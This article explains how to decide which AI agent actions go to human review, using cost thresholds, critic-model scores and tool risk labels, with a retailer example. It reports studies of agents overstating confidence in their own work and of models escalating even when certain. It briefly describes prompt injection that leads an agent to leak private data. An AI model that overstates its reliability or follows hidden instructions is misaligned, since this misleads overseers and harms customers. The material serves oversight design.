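# Which signals should send an AI agent's work to a person: critic scores, tool classes and customer history

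## What is being decided when a case goes to a person?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, using outside tools. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds and change account records. An agent can make mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order or sending a customer's future payments to a stranger's bank account, so the company has to choose which actions a person should review before they take effect. Reviewing more actions catches more errors before they reach customers, but the agent saves little work if people review everything.

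The choice of whether to send a case to a person is made separately for each case, thousands of times a week. Under simple assumptions it has an exact answer, and the main idea behind that answer comes from 1950s work on machines that read print. Deciding what information to base the choice on is harder.

### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The definition excludes programs that contain a language model but do not let it decide the steps of the work, such as a simple chatbot or a classifier that sorts messages by mood. In a support agent, the model reads the customer's message, identifies and fetches the information it lacks, chooses a next step, and repeats this until it finishes the task or stops without finishing.

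The agent fetches information and acts through tool calls. A tool call is one request to an outside function, with the details that function needs, called arguments. "Refund 40 dollars on order 1182" is a call to a refund function with two arguments, an amount and an order number. Some tools only retrieve data, such as an order's details, while others change something, for example by sending an email, updating a record or moving money.

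When an agent uses a tool that a company defines, Anthropic explains, the model returns a structured request, the company's own code carries out the operation, and the code sends the result back to the model. The natural place to check a refund, for example, is between the request and its execution, when the company's software has a full description of what the agent is about to do and no money has moved.

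A handoff is any transfer of a decision or a case from the agent to a person. (OpenAI also uses the word for a transfer between agents, which is not meant here.) The lighter form is the approval gate, where a person allows or refuses one proposed action and the agent then continues. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a customer asks a support agent to cancel order 123, and the agent requests to use its cancellation tool. The software records an interruption instead of running the tool, and returns the pending request with a saved copy of the run. After someone approves or rejects the request, the same run resumes where it stopped, whether the decision comes at once or much later.

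In a takeover, a person finishes the case. A typical example in OpenAI's guide is an agent that has failed several times to understand what the customer wants. A takeover occupies the person for the rest of the conversation, which is longer than an approval gate, where they answer one yes-or-no question. The arithmetic below applies to both, although the cost of the person's time differs. The running example concerns approval gates.

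The same guide advises companies to send sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions to a person until they have more confidence in the agent, giving order cancellations, large refunds and payments as examples. This is a sensible starting point, but it leaves open how large a refund has to be and how much confidence is enough.

### False alarms, misses and the quality of a score

The company has to decide whether to send a case to a person before it knows whether the agent's action is right. It can only use risk signals, meaning anything known before the action that helps predict an error or how much harm it would do. Examples are the size of a refund, a customer's record of past claims, and the score from a critic, which is another model (or a second pass of the same model) that rates the agent's proposed action. The company sets a threshold on one signal or several combined, and cases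 on the riskier side go to a person.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 refunds and 8 of them are wrong. The threshold sends 12 refunds to a reviewer, and 5 of those are wrong. The other 7 are false alarms, which are correct refunds that took up a reviewer's time. The 3 wrong refunds that went through without review are misses. A stricter threshold would catch some of those 3 but cause more false alarms, and a looser one would do the reverse.

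How good a trade-off the company can get depends on two easily confused properties of the critic's score, calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a critic gives 200 refunds a 90% chance of being correct and 180 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 150 are correct, it is overconfident. Discrimination is how well the score ranks wrong outputs above right ones for review. For example, two wrong refunds and three right ones form six pairs of one wrong and one right refund. If the score rates the wrong refund as more likely to be wrong in five of the six pairs, discrimination is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would average about 0.5.

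A score can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. If 92% of refunds are correct, a critic that assigns 92% to every refund is calibrated but can't sort them. A critic that assigns 99% to every correct refund and 97% to every wrong one sorts perfectly, but a company that trusts those figures and reviews everything below 90% will review nothing. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) described a milder case in naive Bayes classifiers, a simple statistical method whose probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1 even though it ranks cases mostly correctly. He recommended keeping the score and finding by experiment the cut-off that corresponds to the desired probability. With enough checked cases, a company can correct for bad calibration this way, but not for bad discrimination, because moving the cut-off doesn't separate cases that the score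 has mixed together.

### The cost rule

The proposed action is correct with probability p. A wrong action that nobody catches costs c_w, and a review costs c_l (w for "wrong", l for "labor"). A correct action that goes through costs nothing extra.

If the company lets the action through, it pays nothing with probability p and c_w with probability 1 − p. The expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it sends the action to a person, it pays c_l whichever way the review comes out, because the reviewer spends the time either way. Review is the cheaper choice when

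c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

and dividing by c_w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

So a case should go to a person when the probability of being correct is below 1 − c_l/c_w or, equivalently, when the probability of error is above c_l/c_w. At equality, the two choices cost the same. Only the ratio of the costs matters. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, a case should go to a person whenever the chance of error is above one in ten.

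A 50% threshold, which sends a case to a person only when the agent is more likely wrong than right, is correct only if an error costs exactly twice as much as a review. Elkan gives the example that it can be rational not to approve a large credit card transaction even when it is most likely legitimate.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, state the rule for agents built on language models and prove that, with perfectly calibrated probabilities, this threshold minimizes expected cost. They call it the unique threshold that does so, which strictly holds only if some cases have probabilities close to it: where a critic returns just a handful of distinct values, any cut-off in the same gap performs equally well. The framing is useful because it treats every tool call as a choice. An agent that issues a refund has, whether or not anyone designed it so, decided against asking.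 (Their experiments on eight language models found most of them badly calibrated about their own accuracy.)

The idea is much older. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read characters spoiled by worn printing and electrical noise. Such a machine could name the character or decline to. Chow gave a weight to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the decision rule with the lowest expected risk. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists the paper as the first to bring rejection into classification. Highleyman (1962) then set out the simple losses used above, with one loss for a misread character, a smaller loss for a rejected one and none for a correct reading. The retailer has the same problem, with asking a person in place of rejection.

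Chow returned to the subject in 1970, and the literature on what is now called the reject option usually starts from that later paper. Its rule is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that with a rejection cost of 0.2 and an error cost of 1, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8; whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. A coarse signal is therefore good enough if it puts cases on the correct side of the threshold.

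### A retailer's support agent

In this invented example, which uses round figures to keep the arithmetic simple, a retailer's support agent proposes 10,000 actions a week. The actions fall into three tool classes (groups of tool calls with similar consequences). Most are order lookups, and the rest are refunds and changes of payout account, the bank account into which the retailer pays money it owes. Reviewing an action costs 4 dollars, whatever its class.

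| Tool class | Actions a week | Cost of an uncaught error | Review pays when the chance of error is above | Confidence needed to act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 6,000 | 2 dollars | never | none |
| Refund | 3,000 | 40 dollars | 10% | 90% |
| Change of payout account | 1,000 | 400 dollars | 1% | 99% |

For lookups the formula gives 1 − 4/2 = −1, and no probability is below −1, so no lookup should go to a person. Checking a lookup costs 4 dollars, but even one that is certain to be wrong does only 2 dollars of damage. Reviewing all 6,000 would cost 24,000 dollars a week and prevent at most 12,000 dollars of damage. This rules out review for six in ten actions without using a critic's score.

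A refund should go through without review if its chance of being correct is above 1 − 4/40, or 90%. At 93%, the expected loss is 2.80 dollars, less than the 4 dollars a review costs. At 85%, the expected loss is 6 dollars, so the refund should go to a person. For payout changes the threshold is 1 − 4/400, or 99%. A change with a 97% chance of being correct has an expected loss of 12 dollars, three times the cost of a review, so it should also go to a person.

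A company that knows nothing about individual cases can still use the same numbers to decide roughly what to review. Reviewing all 3,000 refunds costs 12,000 dollars a week and breaks even if 300 of them are wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 payout changes costs 4,000 dollars and breaks even if only 10 are wrong. If fewer than one refund in ten is wrong, reviewing them all loses money, and a good signal is useful for picking out the minority that are riskier than that. More than one payout change in a hundred may well be wrong. In that case, the default is to review them all, and the signal is useful for finding the ones safe enough to release.

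Elkan's method gives the same thresholds in slightly more steps, and those steps expose a common accounting mistake. He sets out a cost for each combination of decision and truth. For a refund, review costs 4 dollars whether the refund is right or wrong, letting a wrong one through costs 40, and letting a right one through costs 0. A false alarm (reviewing a right refund) therefore costs 4 dollars more than letting it through, and a miss (letting a wrong refund through) costs 36 dollars more than reviewing it. The threshold on the chance of error is the extra cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two extra costs, which is 4/(4 + 36), again 10%.

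A review costs the same whether or not it catches an error, so it is a mistake to count it as free when it does, on the grounds that the decision to review was correct. Elkan found this mistake in a widely used set of German credit data. Its cost table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases. A retailer that made the same mistake would start reviewing some lookups that it should let through. If a lookup had a 30% chance of being correct, letting it through would cost 1.40 dollars on average, and reviewing it would seem to cost only 1.20, because the actual review cost of 4 dollars would be counted only when the lookup was correct.

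### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, which is the assumption least likely to hold for critic scores. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if every estimate is off by the same amount, the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, in either direction. At the retailer, the same bias affects payout changes more than refunds. If a critic overstates every probability by five points, refunds pass when their true probability is 85% or higher, and the worst of them carries an expected loss of 6 dollars, when a review would have cost 4 dollars. Payout changes pass at 94% or higher, and the worst carries an expected loss of 24 dollars. If the critic instead understates every probability by five points, no payout change can reach the required 99%, so people have to review all of them.

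Errors in the estimates may also vary across cases. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes of data. The retailer already has separate thresholds because its costs differ. It would have a second reason to use them if its critic were reliable on refunds but overconfident on payout changes.

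The rule also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they miss some wrong actions, each review is worth less than the rule assumes. It also assumes there are enough reviewers for every case over the threshold, so that each case can be decided separately. When reviewers are scarce, reviewing one case means nobody has time to read another, and the rule doesn't count that loss.

A company in that position, or one that cannot put a figure on c_l, can instead set a ceiling on errors among the actions the agent handles alone, and let the agent handle as many as the ceiling allows. Or it can fix the share of actions the agent must handle alone, and aim for the fewest costly errors within that share. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both aims lead to the same form of rule as Chow's: rank the cases by expected loss, let through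 those below a cut-off, and hold back those above it. Only the cut-off changes, and the company can tune it on data. A score that orders cases correctly by expected loss is enough, even if its values are not probabilities.

Finally, the rule treats the costs as known and fixed, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list among the limits of their model. The 40 dollars for a wrong refund is at best an average. In Elkan's credit card example, the loss from approving a fraud is the amount of the transaction, so the threshold changes with every purchase. The cost of review is also uncertain. Elkan counts wasted time as a cost, and making customers wait can damage goodwill. If the delay does 2 dollars' worth of damage, a review costs 6 dollars instead of 4, and the threshold for refunds drops from 90% to 85%.

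If the cost of an error varies from case to case, information about cost matters as much as information about the probability of error. A critic score bears mainly on the probability, and the tool class mainly on the cost. At 97% confidence, the expected loss is 6 cents for a lookup, 1.20 dollars for a refund and 12 dollars for a payout change. A customer's history can bear on both, since a string of false claims makes the next refund more likely to be wrong, while a large balance makes a wrong payout change more expensive. A company that sorted its queue by critic score alone would put a refund at 80% ahead of a payout change at 97%, but the payout change should come first because its expected loss is 12 dollars and the refund's is 8.

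## How well does a critic score predict that the agent is wrong?

Some critic scores separate an agent's errors from its correct work well, and others do no better than chance. Part of the difference comes from how a company produces the score, but the task, when the critic gives the score and what information it has also matter a great deal.

Researchers usually report discrimination as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the share of pairs from the earlier example of five refunds, and random scores would give about 0.5. For calibration, researchers report the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they group cases by stated probability, measure the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the actual success rate, and average the gaps. An error of 0.30 means the stated probabilities are off by 30 percentage points on average.

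An AUROC figure is easier to interpret in dollars. Suppose that 240 of the retailer's 3,000 weekly refunds (8%) are wrong. Approving every refund without review costs $9,600 a week, or $40 per wrong refund, while reviewing every refund costs $12,000, or $4 each. The retailer could instead review only refunds with more than a 10% chance of error, because above that point the expected loss exceeds the $4 cost of a review.

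| AUROC of the score | Refunds reviewed | Wrong refunds caught | Weekly saving compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 610 | 74 | 510 dollars |
| 0.70 | 790 | 124 | 1,790 dollars |
| 0.85 | 680 | 171 | 4,140 dollars |

These figures assume that the scores of right and wrong refunds follow two bell curves of equal width, that the retailer has calibrated the score, and that reviewers catch every error in the refunds they review. People review about as many refunds at an AUROC of 0.60 as at 0.85, but the refunds they review at 0.85 contain more than twice as many errors. The cost of running the critic reduces the saving, so at an AUROC of 0.60, a critic that costs more than 17 cents a refund loses money.

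### Five ways to produce a score

Stated confidence, a number the model writes down, is the score that takes the least compute. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model for only the probability, from 0 to 1, that the current response or action is correct. This adds a few words of output or one short extra call.

The measured quality of critic scores varies widely. On τ²-bench, where an agent uses tools to solve the problems of a customer played by a language model, *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.485 for airline tasks and 0.523 for retail tasks, both about chance (0.5). The samples are small (50 airline and 114 retail tasks, according to *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026)), and random scores had AUROCs of 0.441 and 0.472 in the same comparison.

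Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) got a much better result in *Last Step Matters* with agents that search the web to answer hard questions. Across five models and three benchmarks, the confidence the agent stated at its last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. A research agent can check a candidate answer against the clues in the question, whereas a support agent that has misread a refund policy may have no way to notice the mistake. That could explain some of the gap, though the models differed too.

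In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 to rate their own work after finishing it. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate, was noticeably better in the recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, improved on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. It did not improve on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

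Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The agents looked more overconfident on the full set, since a wrong answer key can mark an agent's correct work as a failure. A retailer would have the same problem if it checked its critic against careless past reviews.

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because a language model already computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. If the probability is spread over many candidates (high entropy), the model is uncertain, though perhaps only about the wording. The company needs access to these probabilities, and many hosted services return them late or not at all.

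In the tests by Li and colleagues, every token measure did worse than stated confidence in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Perplexity at the last step, which is higher when the model assigns its own text a lower probability, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.85. In *From Sequence to Structure*, the probability of the whole sequence had AUROCs of 0.205 and 0.301 on τ²-bench, so failed runs usually scored higher than successful ones. Length may be one reason, because every extra token lowers the probability of a sequence and a long run therefore gets a low score even if it succeeds.

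Measuring agreement among repeated samples takes much more compute. Li and colleagues ran each task eight times and measured how far the answers agreed. For the two models they compared, the best agreement measure on each benchmark had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86. This was lower than the AUROC for stated confidence on both web-search benchmarks, but higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A retailer using this method to check a refund would have to stop each run before the proposed tool call was executed, or the agent would issue the refund eight times.

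A separate judge model reads the agent's work and gives a verdict. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a judge as a baseline, prompting a strong model to predict whether a finished customer-service run succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 100 difficult programming tasks. Each judge uses the same underlying model as the agent and can read the files but not run the tests.

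After reading the finished work, the judges greatly overestimated how often it succeeded. The judge built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, close to the 0.50 expected from chance. A judgment cost 23 cents on average, or 52 cents when the prompt told the judge to look for bugs. A refund takes less reading than a software patch, but at 23 cents each the critic would cost the retailer 690 dollars a week, more than a score with an AUROC of 0.60 saves.

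A verifier trained on outcomes learns from finished runs labeled as successes or failures. Collecting the labels takes the most work, because each one requires a complete run and often a person to check it. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains such a verifier on features of the whole run, such as uncertainty in the early steps and changes in confidence along the way.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the agent itself to state better confidence, using a small model in two text games and a simulated web shop. At each step, the agent gave a confidence c and received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. A confidence of 0.8 earned 0.96 if the attempt succeeded and 0.36 if it failed. On recorded runs, training raised AUROC from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

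The step number and the length of the output, without any confidence score, did nearly as well as the trained confidence score. They gave AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, matching or beating the trained score in both games but not in the shop. Any company considering paying for a trained verifier should compare it with these two counts first.

Hathidara also trained an agent on live attempts in one of the games. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of that improvement came from learning that it usually fails, as its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent got better at recognizing tasks it would fail, but not at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In the other game, its ability to distinguish attempts did improve slightly in the first few steps. A retailer's verifier might similarly learn that refunds on split orders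 often go wrong, but be unable to identify which of two such refunds is wrong.

### A score for one step and a score for the whole run

If an agent is right 97% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without an error only 74% of the time. In practice, step accuracy is a looser guide to whether the run succeeds, because some errors are harmless and others make the whole run fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore compares using the last, the average and the lowest step score as the score for the run.

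At an approval gate, the retailer needs the probability that the proposed refund is right, given everything that led up to it. A well-formed refund call can still be wrong because the agent misidentified the order three steps earlier. A correct refund can also be part of a run that fails later, when the agent forgets to update an address. τ²-bench does not label individual turns, so its AUROC figures apply to whole runs and are only a rough guide to how well a score would work at a gate.

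Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out how to get from signals at single steps to a belief about the whole run. A small model solves a task and can hand it to a stronger model, not to a person, when it seems likely to fail. The belief starts from the model's usual success rate. Each new signal then shifts it according to how much more common that signal is in successful runs than in failed ones:

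log-odds after step t = initial log-odds + the sum over steps of log(f₁/f₀)

Here f₁ and f₀ are the frequencies of the observed signal in successful and failed runs. Suppose the model usually succeeds 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A burst of hesitation that is twice as common in failed runs halves the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance of success. A second burst halves them again, to a 27% chance. The formula assumes that signals are independent among runs with the same outcome, which Shaikh concedes is false for real text. It would therefore count two hesitations over the same order number as separate evidence.

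Shaikh tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using a simpler belief fitted to running averages of the token signals. Early on, failed runs showed more hesitation than successful ones. Between about 25% and 55% of the way through, the difference disappeared and briefly reversed, so a rule that reacted to the latest step would have been wrong there. The accumulated belief stayed steady during this period, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start to 0.76 at the end.

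Handing over to the stronger model whenever the belief fell below 50% raised accuracy from 62% to 75%. Total token use stayed about the same, because stopping attempts that were likely to fail offset the tokens the stronger model used. If a company hands off to people instead, the few tokens saved do not cover the cost of a 4-dollar review. The experiment covered only one benchmark and one pair of models.

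An early score is an even weaker predictor when agents often change course. In the study by Li and colleagues, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were below 0.70 at 90% of the way. On one benchmark, agents explicitly changed search direction at least once in 87% of runs, and low confidence in an abandoned direction is a poor predictor of whether the final answer is wrong. An approval gate has an advantage because it can use a score computed just before the action.

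Shaikh also gives an upper limit on the cost of bad calibration. If the threshold is set where handing off and carrying on cost the same, the extra cost per decision is at most the cost of an error times the average gap between the stated probability and the one the signals support. At the retailer, an average gap of two percentage points adds at most 80 cents per refund and 8 dollars per payout change.

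### What models do when they decide for themselves

A company could skip the score and let the agent decide when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured what happens then, using eight models from four families and tasks built from recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. (A fifth set, on dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check.)

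Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model received a case and a sentence stating how often a simple rule was right in cases of that kind (the accuracy signal), then made its prediction. In the second, it either acted on the prediction or passed the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the stated accuracy to find the level at which each model passed half of its cases to a person, which they call the model's implicit threshold.

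The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would ask a person more than half the time even if it was certain to be right. Thresholds did not consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5-nano had a higher threshold (91%) than the larger GPT-5-mini, but the smaller Qwen3.5 model had a lower threshold (56%) than the larger one (81%). At the retailer, a model with a threshold of 53% would issue a refund that had a 60% chance of being correct, at an expected loss of 16 dollars.

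DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then withheld the accuracy signal and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behavior. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their true average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an estimate of 80% against a true 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on comments. A retailer that checked calibration only across all actions combined could miss errors like these.

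Better instructions helped some models. After restoring the accuracy signal, the researchers told two models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of asking a person, let them reason more before answering, or did both. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Instruction | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
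| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning, which is further training on worked examples, did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the prompt, compute the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in nearly every case, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

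The prompt still supplied the accuracy signal, so the model only had to do the arithmetic. Without the signal, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. It kept following the procedure but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This does no harm when the cost ratio is so extreme that any plausible accuracy leads to the same choice. At a cost ratio of four, where the choice depends on the accuracy, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The retailer requires 90% confidence for refunds and 99% for payout changes, so guesses between 75% and 85% would send every refund and payout change to a person.

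These results come from yes-or-no predictions rather than tool calls, but they are good reason for the retailer to keep the threshold visible and adjustable in its own software. The retailer still needs a trustworthy probability to compare with the threshold, and fine-tuning did not produce one.

### Is the agent's confidence useful at an approval gate?

In *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) considers an agent's confidence useful when a reviewer is deciding whether the agent's recommendation is correct, which it calls the evaluator pattern. AWS considers confidence less useful in the gate pattern, where the reviewer decides whether to allow a high-risk action, because the agent would not have proposed the action if it thought the action was wrong.

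AWS argues this without offering measurements. Taken literally, the argument is too broad, because it would also apply to recommendations, which an agent chooses too. Choosing removes the cases where the agent had serious doubts, so the remaining scores cluster at the high end, but their ranking can still be informative.

The evidence for AWS's view is mixed. In its favor, Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of all estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%. For all three models, their critics also ranked tasks slightly better before any solution existed than after reading one, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Against it, Li and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 after the agents had settled on an answer. On the τ²-bench retail tasks, which are closest to the retailer's situation, stated confidence was about as good as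 chance.

AWS's advice is still a sensible default for payout changes, for two better reasons. First, the retailer needs 99% confidence before it lets one through, and a score that bunches near the top can rarely separate a 97% case from a 99.5% case. Second, if a fraudster writes a convincing request to redirect a customer's payments, the agent's confidence reflects how well the action fits the fraudster's story. AWS recommends checks that don't depend on the agent, such as company policy rules, comparison with normal behavior, and warnings from software that screens incoming messages for manipulation. For refunds, where the required confidence is lower, the retailer can test the agent's own score on past cases before deciding whether to drop it.

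### Errors that agent and critic share

A separate critic helps only if it notices errors that the agent missed. In Shaikh's programming test, the smaller model failed 97 tasks and the larger one failed 49. The two models had 43 failed tasks in common, compared with about 18 expected if their failures had been unrelated. They came from the same family, which may have increased the overlap.

Agreement between models from different companies can be just as misleading. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict success before any work began, all three gave the same verdict on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared verdicts were correct. When the prompt told the models to look for bugs in finished work, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared verdicts were correct. A retailer that released refunds whenever three critics agreed could be treating one shared mistake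 as three independent confirmations.

Shared errors are also hard to detect. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some failing cases the same signals as successful ones. As these cases rose from zero to 30% of failures, final accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the share of cases handed off fell from 47% to 37%. A shorter review queue can therefore mean that the critic is missing more errors.

Critics may also favor work by their own model. In a small test on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini rated its own patches lower than GPT's, at 72% and 91%. GPT's patches succeeded more often in the main experiment, so part of both gaps may reflect real quality. Every pairing was overconfident, and none had an AUROC above 0.57, so choosing a critic from another company isn't enough by itself.

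### What the critic should see

Kaddour and colleagues varied what their critics read and what the prompt asked the critics to do. Each table cell gives AUROC, then calibration error.

| Critic's job | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the task before any work | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.53, 0.77 | 0.64, 0.38 |
| Judge the finished patch | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.66 | 0.55, 0.37 |
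| Look for bugs in the patch, then judge it | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.57, 0.53 | 0.64, 0.24 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation: a neat-looking solution raises the critic's confidence and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a patch that ultimately failed added a missing field to the list of data that a program fetched. The ordinary critic gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting critic gave it 25% after reading further and finding that another part of the program would drop the field again.

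Telling a critic to look for bugs doesn't always help it distinguish good patches from bad ones. For GPT, the instruction lowered the scores of both by almost the same amount, which improved calibration but not the ranking. Fitting a correction curve to GPT's ordinary scores reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting instruction, but the corrected scores still ranked patches barely better than chance. For Gemini and Claude, the scores of bad patches fell more than those of good ones, which is what a company wants, but the samples were too small to confirm this.

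For a refund, these results suggest that the retailer should first show the critic the customer's messages, the order record and the refund policy, and ask what refund, if any, is due. After the critic answers, the retailer should show it the agent's proposed call and ask for reasons the call might be wrong. The retailer should leave out the agent's own explanation at first, because it is the part most likely to make a wrong refund look reasonable. None of these studies tested this order of questions on refunds, so the retailer would have to use its own past cases to compare it with a plain request for a verdict.

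AWS suggests not using the critic to check anything a reviewer could verify in ten seconds. A reviewer can quickly see whether a refund matches an item's price, but needs longer to find that the same item was already refunded under another order number. A critic with access to the records can look for the earlier refund before the case reaches a reviewer.

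## How much can be decided from the tool and the details of the call?

Six in ten actions at the retailer are order lookups, which are never worth reviewing, so the tool alone is enough to decide what to do with them. Many of the rest can be decided from the details of the call, such as whether a refund is for 5 dollars or 5,000, without using a model's confidence score. Checking the tool and its arguments takes almost no computing. The check also runs in the retailer's own software, so a persuasive message can't change the result.

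### Sorting tools by the damage an error can do

The broadest division is between tools that only read data and tools that change something. For the second group, it matters whether someone can undo the change. A wrong delivery address costs almost nothing if someone corrects it before the parcel leaves, but the price of the parcel if nobody does. A change therefore counts as reversible only if someone is likely to notice the error in time.

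Even a read-only tool can be dangerous because of the data it exposes. A lookup that shows one customer another customer's address changes no records, but the retailer can't undo the disclosure. It also matters who bears the loss. A wrong refund costs the retailer money, whereas a wrong payout change can take money from a customer who isn't part of the conversation.

OpenAI recommends rating every tool as low, medium or high risk. Its guide bases the rating on whether the tool can change data, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is involved. A high rating can trigger an automatic check before the tool runs, or a handoff to a person. The retailer might rate lookups low, refunds medium and payout changes high.

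A company that has no cost estimates can reasonably start with three grades, but they don't show how much the cost of an error differs between classes. At the retailer, a wrong refund costs 20 times as much as a wrong lookup, and a wrong payout change costs ten times as much as a wrong refund. A company needs those ratios to set a rule for when to review.

OpenAI's guide gives two triggers for human intervention, which are high-risk actions and exceeding a limit on failures. The failure limit catches problems that aren't visible in any single call, such as an agent that is stuck and has repeated the same harmless order lookup 15 times.

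### Labels that come with the tool

Some tools come with labels that describe their risk. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets an agent discover and call tools on outside servers, such as a parcel carrier's tracking system. The project's blog describes four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, that a server can attach to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The last two columns below apply these labels to the retailer's tools.

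| Label | What "yes" declares | Assumed if missing | Refund | Change of payout account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | No | No |
| Destructive | Changes may delete or overwrite, not just add | Yes | Arguably no | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | No | Yes |
| Open-world | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | Yes | Yes | No |

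The protocol treats an unlabeled tool as the riskiest kind. But labels can mislead even when they are applied in good faith. A refund adds a payment and deletes nothing, so a careful developer could label it non-destructive although the money is gone. The idempotent label is more useful here because it shows whether an agent that retries a refund after a lost connection may pay twice.

None of the four labels covers the amount of money, the sensitivity of the data or the people affected. Five proposals for new or related labels were open in March 2026, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the labels in the July 2026 revision of the standard.

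The labels also come from whoever runs the server, and the protocol doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) therefore requires the software that runs the agent to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the documentation for one of the official software development kits, says developers should never use an untrusted server's labels to decide how to use tools.

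Wrong labels from an untrusted server are dangerous mainly when they make a tool look safer than it is. If a tool is wrongly labeled read-only, the retailer may let a harmful call through, whereas a tool wrongly labeled destructive only causes an unnecessary review. The retailer should classify outside tools itself and give the agent credentials that permit only what each tool's class allows. Because servers can add or change tools later, any new or altered tool should start in the strictest class.

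A label on one tool can't show what several tools can do together. The MCP blog post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three may follow instructions hidden in a message and send private data to a stranger.

A support agent that can send email has all three in nearly every conversation, because it reads messages from strangers and looks up orders. The retailer can reduce the danger by having its software restrict the arguments, for example by limiting lookups to the signed-in customer's orders and emails to the address already on file.

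### Why the name of the tool is too coarse

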